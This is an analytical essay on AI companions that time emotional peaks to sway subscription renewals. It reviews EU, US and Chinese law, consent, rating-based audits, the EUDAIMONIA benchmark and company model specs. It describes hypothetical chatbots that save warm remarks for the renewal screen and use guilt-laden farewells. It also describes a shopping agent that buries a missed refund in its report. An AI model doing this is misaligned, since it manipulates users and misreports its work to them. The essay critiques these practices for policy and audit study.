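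Neither user would learn about the ending from any of these notices. If the woman lives in New York and chats for 20 minutes, she learns at the start that she isn't communicating with a human, and the three-hour reminder never appears. The same notice would be equally accurate if the warm remark came first. The duty covers only the AI label, one of the four kinds of notice compared in the last section. The company doesn't have to disclose that it optimises for renewals, or that the chatbot times its remarks.

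New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that fails to show the notice, according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). California lets people who suffer an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the company in the example can avoid both by adding one sentence to the top of the chat, without changing how the chat ends.

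### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. Since August 2, 2026, it has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's draft guidelines listed AI companions among the covered systems and set the first interaction as the deadline for the notice, according to the law firm Covington.

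The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, approved the content of the guidelines but put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines apply only once they are adopted, but the duties don't depend on them and have applied since August. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply with one further duty, marking AI-generated content. A mark showing that a machine wrote the warm remark wouldn't explain to the woman why it came last.

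The European Commission expects transparency to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). That may be true of a chatbot that pretends to be human. But Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires transparency about AI and doesn't restrict its use, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

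Article 50 comes closer to addressing emotional sequencing where it requires companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. A companion that listened to the woman's voice to judge when she was happiest, and then showed her the renewal screen, would probably need to disclose that it was reading her emotions. But the act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as voice or facial features. A companion that inferred the same thing from her typed words would fall outside the definition, even if it showed her the renewal screen at the same moment.

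### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans some manipulative systems outright. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which is also what critics of emotional sequencing want to protect. To use the ban against the companion, a regulator would have to establish four things:

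1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. It materially distorts their behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique best fits "purposefully manipulative." The woman can read every message, so nothing is subliminal like a picture flashed for a fraction of a second, and true remarks are hard to call deceptive. The line in the system prompt makes the technique purposeful. The act's preamble says people either don't consciously notice manipulative techniques or notice them but can't control or resist them. Telling the woman about the ending would therefore not automatically take the technique outside the ban.

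If the ending had emerged from training on user ratings, "purposefully" would be much harder to prove, but the company couldn't simply plead ignorance. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, providers should not release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. One of the guidelines' examples is a general-purpose chatbot that uses manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. Before releasing it, the provider should take proportionate measures such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls.

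The second element is more debatable. The woman knows the price and the terms, and is wrong only about how good the past month was. A regulator could argue that this is what she most needs to know when deciding whether to renew. The company could answer that it put her in a good mood, as advertisers do every day. The preamble gives this answer some support by saying that common and legitimate commercial practices aren't harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with the law.

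The fixed-date test described earlier could provide evidence on the third element. Suppose 30% of users renew when the offer follows an ordinary chat, and 33% renew when it follows the arranged ending. If the ending deters nobody from renewing, 3 of every 33 renewals after it (about 9%) depended on it. That is good evidence that the ending changed behaviour across a group, and the article covers groups as well as individuals. It would be poor evidence for one user's claim, because on these figures there is about a 91% chance that she would have renewed anyway.

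The case would probably fail on the fourth element. A €20 monthly subscription costs €240 a year, which is hard to describe as significant harm. The preamble refers to serious effects on health or finances, and it allows for harm that accumulates over time. A user who spent thousands on extras, or withdrew from her family over many months, would have a stronger case. Even then, the regulator would have to connect the harm to how the chatbot arranged its endings, not just to heavy use.

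Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are severe. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree, but a regulator that follows them is unlikely to start with a borderline case.

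Article 5(1)(b) would help the boy a little more. It bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they don't use a manipulative technique. It still requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The list doesn't include loneliness or grief, two of the most likely reasons for an adult to grow attached to a companion.

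### Consumer law in Europe

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices has no such harm threshold and is probably the better tool. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive defines distortion in almost the same words as the AI Act, as appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leading them into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. Keeping a subscription counts as a transaction.

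The renewal figures of 30% and 33% would be relevant here, and €20 would be enough. The regulator would still have to show that a diligent company wouldn't arrange its endings this way, which is uncertain because nobody has set a professional standard for how a companion should end a chat. But a company would struggle to defend the practice as diligent if it were unwilling to describe it to its customers. The Commission's guidelines confirm that consumer law applies alongside the AI Act, so the companion could comply with Article 5 and still break consumer law.

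The directive also forbids a trader to hide material information, or to provide it in an unclear or untimely way, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to make a different decision about a transaction. This rule fits the shopping agent better than the companion, where the company moved only a compliment. The shopping agent put the missed $90 refund in the middle of its report, between a restaurant booking and a cheap hotel. If the company then asks for permission to make more purchases, or for another month's fee, a regulator could argue that the order of the report obscured something the user needed to know.

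The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, is of limited use here. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions. But it covers only platforms that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat with a companion doesn't do. An app where people publish chatbot characters for others to use might qualify in part. The article also doesn't apply to practices covered by the unfair practices directive, so it would add little to a case about renewals.

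The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act can't yet protect users from peak-end sequencing.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

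Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and it protects adults as well as children. To be deceptive, a practice must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. If the company advertised that its chatbot never tries to influence purchases, the line in the system prompt would make that claim false. Without such a claim, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to argue that silence about the ending was misleading.

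Unfairness has a different test. The practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

A small injury to each person can be enough if many people suffer it. If a million subscriptions come up for renewal in a month, raising the renewal rate from 30% to 33% adds 30,000 renewals, worth $600,000 at $20 each. The company would say that users can avoid the injury by declining to renew. The FTC could reply that people can't guard against an ordering they don't know about. The benefits would be harder to assess, because some of the 30,000 may be glad they stayed.

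Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that fosters emotional dependence. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies to supply information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. Neither the request nor the orders establish that a company broke the law.

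States have similar laws. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. Those cases may show how willing courts are to apply general consumer law to the design of conversations.

### Limits on emotional tactics with minors

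Ten of the twelve state laws impose extra duties when the user is a minor, according to Tobey and colleagues, but the details differ widely. Connecticut forbids companies from offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the product is capable of certain harmful interactions, whereas most states require reasonable measures to prevent them.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the wording that comes nearest to emotional sequencing. If a company knows that a user is a minor, or aims its product at minors, it has to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The bill gives eight examples, including:

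- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- simulated distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave
- prompts to return for emotional support
- requests for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going

The boy's warm remark might match none of these. One deserved compliment isn't excessive, and a plain renewal screen doesn't present the relationship as depending on payment. But the word "including" means the list isn't complete, so the attorney general could argue that saving the remark for the renewal screen is another technique of the same kind. The system prompt would support that argument because it records the purpose.

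The examples fit the begging farewells in De Freitas's experiments much better. "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly simulates distress. The hint of "one more thing" kept people chatting longest and simulates no distress, but it might count as a statement designed to discourage breaks, which is also on the list.

Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law, so users can sue as well. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* lists remedies including injunctions and actual damages, which courts can increase up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000. A family that sued on its own would face the 91% problem.

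California's Adam's Law, which Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, has a similar list for users under 18. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from using praise "disproportionate to the context", claiming a special relationship with the child, encouraging emotional reliance or suggesting the child needs to return often. A warm remark that the child has earned could comply with all of these rules and still appear just before the renewal screen.

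The law's definition of a dark pattern looks like a better fit, but its ban on dark patterns applies only to the interfaces for the law's own safety features, such as parental controls. The definition covers any design choice with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", so an arranged ending could well meet it if it did change renewals. Even so, the ban would stop a company from hiding the button that limits a child's chats, but not from arranging what the chatbot says in them.

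Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours per day, and turns off push notifications and long-term conversational memory. Without that memory, the chatbot has less personal material for a moving remark. The time limits could be less effective against peak-end sequencing than they seem, because duration neglect implies that people will remember a shorter chat about as fondly as a long one with the same peak and ending. A fixed limit also lets the company predict when a chat will end, so the chatbot could save its best remark for the last minute.

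Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue too, but a claim for financial harm has to exceed $1,000. At $20 a month, the boy would have to pay for more than four years to reach that.

### New York's twelve features

New York went further when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on October 28, 2026. From January 1, 2027, companies may not give minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. The features include outputs that:

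- imply a personal relationship with the user
- make emotional appeals or express the chatbot's personal opinions
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions without a prompt
- use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before

Most remarks that could create an emotional peak would break one of these rules. "I'm proud of how you handled that call with your sister" expresses an opinion and may count as flattery. If the boy mentioned the call last week, the remark also uses personal information from an earlier session. The company would break the law by including it anywhere in the conversation.

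New York thus limits emotional sequencing indirectly, by removing much of the emotional material a company could sequence. Suppose the boy rates his messages as the woman did, and the company replaces the remark he rates 8 with a plain reply he rates 5. The peak-end formula then gives (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 for the order 5, 5, 4, 3 and (5 + 5) / 2 = 5 for the order 3, 4, 5, 5. The order still changes the result by one point, down from 2.5. The company might break no rule by placing a funny answer about homework just before the renewal screen.

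One of the twelve features, outputs that optimise engagement, could also matter, but only if the optimisation overrides the product's safety guardrails. The attorney general can add further features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, which might allow a ban on particular kinds of timing.

The law also affects adults. A company may offer the restricted features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and found that the user is not a minor. Until the company checks her age, the woman gets the same restricted chatbot as the boy. Once she proves that she is an adult, this law no longer protects her from any kind of ending.

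### Rules on timing itself

California came close to regulating the timing of chatbot rewards in 2025. An earlier version of SB 243, as summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging more engagement or use. The clause was still in the bill when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it that July, but the enacted law doesn't contain it.

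The part about intervals fits Harris's model, in which the hardest product to leave is usually mediocre and very occasionally wonderful. It fits the renewal case less well, because a warm remark on the same evening every month is quite predictable. The part about engagement would have covered the companion more easily, but also many ordinary products, since every app maker wants people to use its app.

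China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 that addressed emotional influence on decisions more directly. The draft would have banned using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to induce users of any age to make unreasonable decisions. It also proposed a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. A warm remark timed for the renewal screen could plausibly count as an emotional trap, though a regulator would have to decide what makes paying $20 for another month an unreasonable decision.

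Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, ahead of the state's companion law. At the start of September the rules were still a proposal, but Tobey and colleagues expected them to shape enforcement.

### Proof and consent

The rules that do restrict influence differ in whom they protect, what an enforcer has to prove, and whether a company could defend itself by getting the user's agreement:

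| Rule | Who it protects | What an enforcer must prove | Does consent help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Everyone | Technique, impaired decision, changed behaviour and significant harm | No exception, but an informed user is harder to call impaired |
| EU unfair practices directive | Consumers | Lack of diligence and a likely change in transactions | No exception, but clear information weakens the case |
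| FTC Act, unfairness | Consumers | Substantial, unavoidable injury that outweighs the benefits | Disclosure may make the injury avoidable |
| Washington | Known minors and users of products aimed at minors | No reasonable measures against manipulative techniques | No exception in the text |
| Adam's Law | Under-18s, plus adults if a company protects everyone instead of checking ages | No reasonable measures against the listed outputs | Parents can change default settings, but not the rules on outputs |
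| S9051B | Under-18s, plus adults until an age check | A banned feature | No, contract waivers are void |

An adult's protection therefore depends mostly on general consumer law, where disclosure can count in the company's favour. The experiments on warnings suggest that a notice can leave much of a chatbot's influence in place. A company could publish a sentence about how its chatbot ends conversations, keep most of the extra renewals those endings produce, and have a better legal defence than before.

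For minors, the laws mostly avoid this problem by restricting the chatbot's behaviour directly. At least when a public authority brings the case, it does not have to prove that a particular child would otherwise have decided differently. This approach requires legislators to describe the forbidden behaviour in advance, and critics argue that they have done this badly.

### The dispute over bans

Ambrose (2026) makes the broadest case against these laws in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Ambrose accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed for social media, such as age checks for everyone and content restrictions. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot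 bills, and the resulting patchwork could be hard to comply with and do little for children.

The report also advises policymakers against regulating time limits, blaming sycophancy or relying on warning labels. It recommends parental controls, disclosure of paid content, more research and an optional setting on a child's device that tells apps the user is underage.

The advice to do more research before writing detailed rules suits emotional sequencing well, because nobody has yet shown that the order of emotional moments in a live AI conversation changes a later choice. A ban on certain orders would be based on studies of cold water, noises and colonoscopies. Parental controls are less convincing. A parent can limit the boy to an hour a day or read his chats, but every message would be true and friendly, and the parent couldn't see that the chatbot had held one back.

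The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that the definition in an earlier version of the New York bill covers homework tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants that pose none of the dangers of companions. The final law exempts tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally, even if they can respond on other topics. A general-purpose assistant that also shops or books hotels is probably still covered.

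Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, collects hard cases from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child reveals something painful, the chatbot's reply "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a candy bar on Tuesday, the rule on personal information may prevent the chatbot from giving a warning. It is also unclear whether a single unexpected output violates the law. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague wording raises First Amendment concerns.

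The allergy example shows a serious flaw in the rule, which would make the chatbot less safe in order to make it less companionable. An exception for safety information would fix this. The uncertainty about flattery is harder to remove, though California's reference to praise out of proportion to the context gives companies slightly more guidance.

Supporters reply that disclosure and voluntary measures have not been enough. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said lawmakers could no longer tell parents they were taking their children's safety seriously unless they acted. He referred to Adam Raine, the teenager California named its law after, whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, calls New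 York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to ABC News.

The case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for children, who have less experience of being sold things, and for irreversible harms. It is much weaker for an adult who may have wasted $20. Supporters of early action can also point out that companies hold the data on renewals and return visits, so waiting for proof gives them a reason not to publish it.

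Even so, a broad ban on emotional sequencing would be a mistake. Every conversation has an order, and a regulator would have to decide which order was neutral. Companies might respond by making their chatbots emotionally flat throughout, which would also remove kind goodbyes and therapy sessions that end on real progress.

A narrower rule could target the renewal case and leave those alone. It would bar companies from using a user's emotional state to decide when to show her an offer, and from letting the chatbot's replies depend on when her subscription is due for renewal. Both parts would be needed, because under the first alone a company could fix the date of the offer and then arrange an especially moving chat for that evening. With both in place, some offers would still follow pleasant conversations, but only by chance.

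Such a rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. An investigator could check whether the billing date reaches the chatbot and whether mood data reaches the payment system, without judging how warm a remark was or what the woman would otherwise have done. An honest company could also follow it easily. But the rule would not stop a companion from ending every evening on a high note to bring users back the next day, because there is no offer to separate from the conversation.

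## Consent, user controls and audits of ordering

A company could deal with these everyday endings by asking users whether they want them, giving users more control, or no longer rewarding the system for producing them. Outsiders would also need a way to check what the company has done.

### What a user would be agreeing to

Consent requires that the user be able to refuse, so a notice alone is not enough. To agree to arranged endings, the woman would have to understand that the chatbot times its warmest messages, and that this can improve her memory of an evening without improving the evening itself. She would also need to know which of her decisions the company hopes to influence and what happens if she refuses. If the alternative is a noticeably colder chatbot, she may accept the timing just to keep the warmth.

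Consent given once at sign-up is poorly suited to months of conversation, because both the user's needs and the chatbot can change. A user who joined for recipe ideas in January may be talking about her divorce by October. Slingshot AI tests new prompts on its users for about 48 hours at a time, so someone who agreed to one way of ending conversations could soon get another.

Asking her again every few months would rely on her memory. If the ordering works, she remembers the evenings as better than they were and is more likely to approve of it. Kahneman and colleagues' imaginary physician had the same problem with patients who would refuse the extra pain beforehand and ask for it again afterwards. It would be fairer to switch the arranged endings off for two weeks, then show her how she had rated moments during her chats with and without them before asking. Even this isn't neutral, since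 plain endings may seem flat at first because she is used to arranged ones.

Attachment makes it harder for users to refuse consent. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions that had ended or changed. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company running it, and some described the company as an enemy that was tearing the companion apart. One person described repeatedly trying to restore a lost companion as an addiction they couldn't stop. If the company asked such a user whether its chatbot may hold back warm remarks, she might see the question as interference with a friend, but she might say yes to please the companion if it asked. We can't tell from these posts how common such attachment is, but consent from someone in that state is weak evidence of what they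 would want with some emotional distance.

The 16-year-old boy can become just as attached, and a parent who consented for him would be approving something they couldn't see in his chats. For minors, ruling out endings arranged for commercial reasons would be safer than asking anyone's permission.

### Agreeing to a purpose

Consent works better when it covers one purpose. A coaching app could ask, "Would you like each session to finish on something you did well, to help you keep going until your exam in June?" From this, the user learns how sessions will be ordered, why, and when the ordering will stop. She can decide whether she shares that goal and, in June, judge whether the ordering helped.

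A clause in the terms of service might instead allow the company to "adapt the content and timing of conversations to improve your experience". This would cover both the coaching session and a warm remark saved for the renewal screen, so a user who wanted the coaching would have no way to refuse the remark.

The purpose of an ordering can change after users agree to it, though. Sessions that end on progress may also make people more likely to buy the next course, and the company will notice. The agreement should therefore exclude sessions just before a payment decision. People who are asked separately about too many purposes start clicking yes without reading, so a company should ask only about orderings that affect something users care about. It probably doesn't need to ask about a kind goodbye.

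### Ratings during the chat

A company that trains on ratings given after a chat could also ask a random sample of users how they feel, once, at a random moment during the chat. Averaged over many people, the answers would approximate experienced value. One question per chat is enough, and asking for repeated live ratings can weaken the effect of order.

Combining live and later ratings in the reward reduces the incentive to reorder but doesn't remove it. The woman's Tuesday and Thursday both average 5 in live ratings, while the peak-end formula gives later ratings of 5.5 and 8. If the reward weights live and later ratings equally, Tuesday gets 5.25 and Thursday gets 6.5. Reordering still gains 1.25 points, half the gain when only later ratings count.

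Using only live ratings would remove that gain, but it would also penalise a chatbot for helping someone through a painful subject. It may be better to collect both kinds of rating and investigate when they diverge. Asking for a score out of 10 in the middle of a conversation about a bereavement would also be crass, but if the company leaves those conversations out, it loses data on the intense chats where the peak-end effect is probably strongest.

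Live ratings could also show the woman how far to correct her memory when she decides whether to renew, which a notice can't do. The renewal screen could show the 12 ratings she gave during the month and their average of 5. That average is only a rough guide, because if her ratings typically vary by about 2 points, 12 of them would fix it to within about 1.1 points either way. The company would also have to ask at random moments, since otherwise it could ask mostly when she seemed happy.

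### Payments and return visits

A company could also move renewal offers out of the chat and send them on a fixed date, no earlier than the morning after a conversation. It could lose all the extra renewals its arranged endings had produced, worth $600,000 a month in the earlier example with a million subscriptions. Some users would miss the message and lose access they wanted. The delay would let the woman's mood settle, but she would still remember how last night's chat ended, so the delay would reduce the influence of her immediate mood more than the peak-end effect.

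A shopping agent often needs an answer straight away, so delay isn't practical. It could instead report problems first, then costs, then successes. As in the missed refund example, this order needn't lower the remembered value. It would still put good news just above the approval button, so a request for wider spending powers should list the month's failures beside the button. Making failures so prominent would lead some users to refuse an agent that had done well.

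Excluding return visits from training rewards would probably be the hardest change for the company, because the alternatives, such as questionnaires, are slower and less complete. The company might therefore keep a version that users stop using, without complaining, because it doesn't help them.

A company could also easily get around the exclusion by accident. Heart reactions predicted return visits at Meta, so a model trained on hearts could learn some of the same habits. A company that trains without return visits but releases whichever version brings the most people back has only moved the incentive to a later stage. A workable compromise would keep return visits out of both training and the choice between versions, and treat a sharp fall in them as a reason to look for a fault.

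### Two ways to audit an ordering

One audit would compare chats that come shortly before a commercial decision with chats that don't. The auditor would:

1. collect chats from users whose renewal offer is due within a day, and a matching set from users with no offer due within a week
2. have raters score the warmth of each chatbot message, in shuffled order and without seeing the billing dates
3. put the messages back in order and record where the warmest one came.

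These results are invented:

| | Offer due within a day | No offer within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chats, one per user | 400 | 400 |
| Average warmth, 0–10 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Warmest message in the last fifth of the chat | 42% | 25% |

If the warmest message were equally likely to come at any point in a chat, it would fall in the last fifth about 20% of the time. In ordinary chats it falls there 25% of the time, perhaps because goodbyes are often warm. The extra 17 points before an offer (95% confidence interval about 11 to 23) would be hard to explain innocently, since renewal dates mostly depend on when people signed up and the two groups of chats are about equally warm overall.

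The audit would miss a companion that saved its warmest remark for last every evening, because both columns would then show 42%. It would also miss an ordering that depended on something other than warmth, such as relief after an argument.

A second audit would compare how people feel during chats with how they remember them. The company would randomly assign users to one of two versions of the chatbot. Within each version, some people would give one live rating at a random moment, and others would rate the whole chat the next day. Suppose 500 people in each of the four groups gave these (also invented) ratings:

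| Version | Average live rating | Average rating the next day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| New | 5.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

The new version makes people remember their chats as better without improving how they feel during them. The gap between remembered and in-the-moment ratings has grown by 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 if individual ratings typically vary by 2 points. The comparison between versions matters because a gap in one version alone could arise from people using the scale differently when they judge a whole evening.

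This audit would catch a companion that arranges every ending, but it could easily miss one that does so only on renewal nights, because an extra 1.1 points on one evening in thirty raises the monthly average by less than 0.04. The audit could also raise a false alarm, because a hard conversation may help a user in ways she only appreciates the next day. Neither audit would show that the ordering changed users' decisions. Showing that would take an experiment that randomises the order.

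Both audits depend on the company's cooperation. Only the company can match chats to billing dates, and the chats may be very private. It could give auditors the warmth scores and positions without the text, but then somebody would have to check the scoring. Auditors could avoid these problems by creating test accounts that follow the same script and differ only in their renewal dates. The comparison would be cleaner, but a few weeks with a scripted user can't reproduce a year-long relationship.

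### The EUDAIMONIA benchmark

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test for part of this problem. Twenty-six language models replied to 969 opening messages taken or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations. Another model then judged the replies against nine rules, such as not flattering users and not inventing a human life story, making 3,147 checks for each model. Overall violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3.

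One rule forbids engagement hooks, which are tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. The judge looked for tactics including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, invitations to come back and warmth that exceeds the request. Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks. Across all the models, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. The researchers chose messages that had already led at least one model to break the rule, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.

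The figure also depends heavily on the judge, since GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same replies. On a sample of 20 replies, pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. Claude agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, so the lower estimate is more believable. Rephrasing users' messages without changing their meaning also flipped the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule. The overall ranking of models hardly changed from judge to judge, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

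The main test can't see ordering, because it covers one reply to one message. A smaller test uses 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one broke a rule. Hooks account for 26% of the checks there, compared with 16% in the main test, so they may be relatively more common later in a conversation. But the smaller test can't detect a saved remark either, for several reasons:

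- The judge sees the earlier messages but evaluates only the latest reply.
- The earlier replies all come from ChatGPT, so the model being tested never had a chance to make the remark sooner.
- A violation counts the same wherever it occurs.

The woman's warm message might count as a hook on both Tuesday and Thursday, or on neither evening. Huang and colleagues prohibit using intermittent rewards to bring people back in their wider design code, but the benchmark doesn't test that rule. They also treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult can override, and the judge ignores hooks if the user explicitly asked for a companion. This is reasonable for role-play, but a company that runs a companion app could treat signing up as such a request, and therefore as consent to hooks in every chat.

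In these results, model judges agreed with people on only 65% to 70% of verdicts about flattery, while people agreed with one another on 90%. An auditor who used a model to score warmth in the first audit would therefore need people to check a good sample of its scores.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Many companion apps run on other companies' models, and those companies' rules may limit what the apps can do. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presents the October 2026 version of its public description of how its models should behave. One of the Model Spec's five central values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

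In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage criticising any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, but to leave the decision to her. A chatbot that used a warm ending to get a quick yes would do the opposite. The 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also ruled out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that these prohibitions haven't changed. In March 2026, OpenAI described a further commitment to optimise for users' benefit rather than revenue.

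*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic, which makes Claude, addresses the method of influence more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to persuade people with evidence, good arguments and relevant emotional appeals, not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It considers influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to the publicity test. It also wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

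If a companion app's system prompt instructed Claude to save its warmest remark for the renewal screen, these principles would give Claude good reason to refuse. They help less if training has produced the same habit without anyone noticing, because Claude can't judge whether it would be comfortable disclosing a pattern it hasn't detected.

An outsider could only partly check whether either company keeps its commitments. Anyone can test a model's replies, for example by giving it the renewal prompt to see whether it complies. But a commitment not to optimise for revenue applies to rewards that outsiders can't see, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. It also admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article. So if a model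 did arrange its endings, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the company had broken its commitment or hadn't finished training the model to follow it.

Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the reports it publishes with new models. That would help only if Anthropic tested for emotional ordering. Vague language is another obstacle. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Claude's constitution for leaving its ethical terms undefined. They recommend anchoring those terms in human rights law, but that wouldn't settle whether a kind remark came too late in a conversation.

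Anthropic concedes that behaviour based on judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than behaviour based on strict rules. It favours clear rules where the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation. Renewal offers seem to be such a case. A promise to withhold billing dates from any companion built on Claude would be much easier to verify than a promise not to manipulate.

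### Endings that let people go

A companion could also use a well-planned ending to help someone leave. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves tended to describe more closure than people whose companion had changed after an update. Those who thought the change could be reversed often got stuck trying to fix it, for instance by moving old conversations to another service. The researchers suggest that people who choose to leave know what has ended and why. But posts from people who chose to leave were less common, and these people may already have been more ready to move on.

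They drew four design principles from this: give people clear closure, help them move on as well as mourn, use role-play as practice for real relationships, and direct people towards human contact. Their sample designs show the companion as a small cloud, so that users expect from the start that it won't last. When a user has done something difficult, such as contacting a friend despite her anxiety, the app invites her to consider finishing. The companion describes the relationship as having a beginning, a middle and an end, and the app then reviews what she has achieved with other people. Another screen helps her write to a friend she hasn't contacted for a while.

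The review is also emotional sequencing, because it puts a high point at the end. But the user knows she is saying goodbye, and the high point consists of things she did outside the app. The review could still backfire if people return to what they remember fondly, since a beautiful last evening might make her download the app again a week later.

Nobody has tested these designs yet. A trial could randomly assign departing users to the full farewell or a short, clear goodbye, and ask them a few months later whether they had returned and how much time they were spending with other people. A company that sells subscriptions has little reason to pay for such a trial, or to suggest that a contented customer leave.

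An invitation to leave can also be unkind. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some people turn to companions because they have no accepting person to talk to, and one user in their study credited a companion with giving them the confidence to come out as transgender. The woman should be able to set her own end date, change it, or decline the invitation, and the app shouldn't raise it again the next evening.
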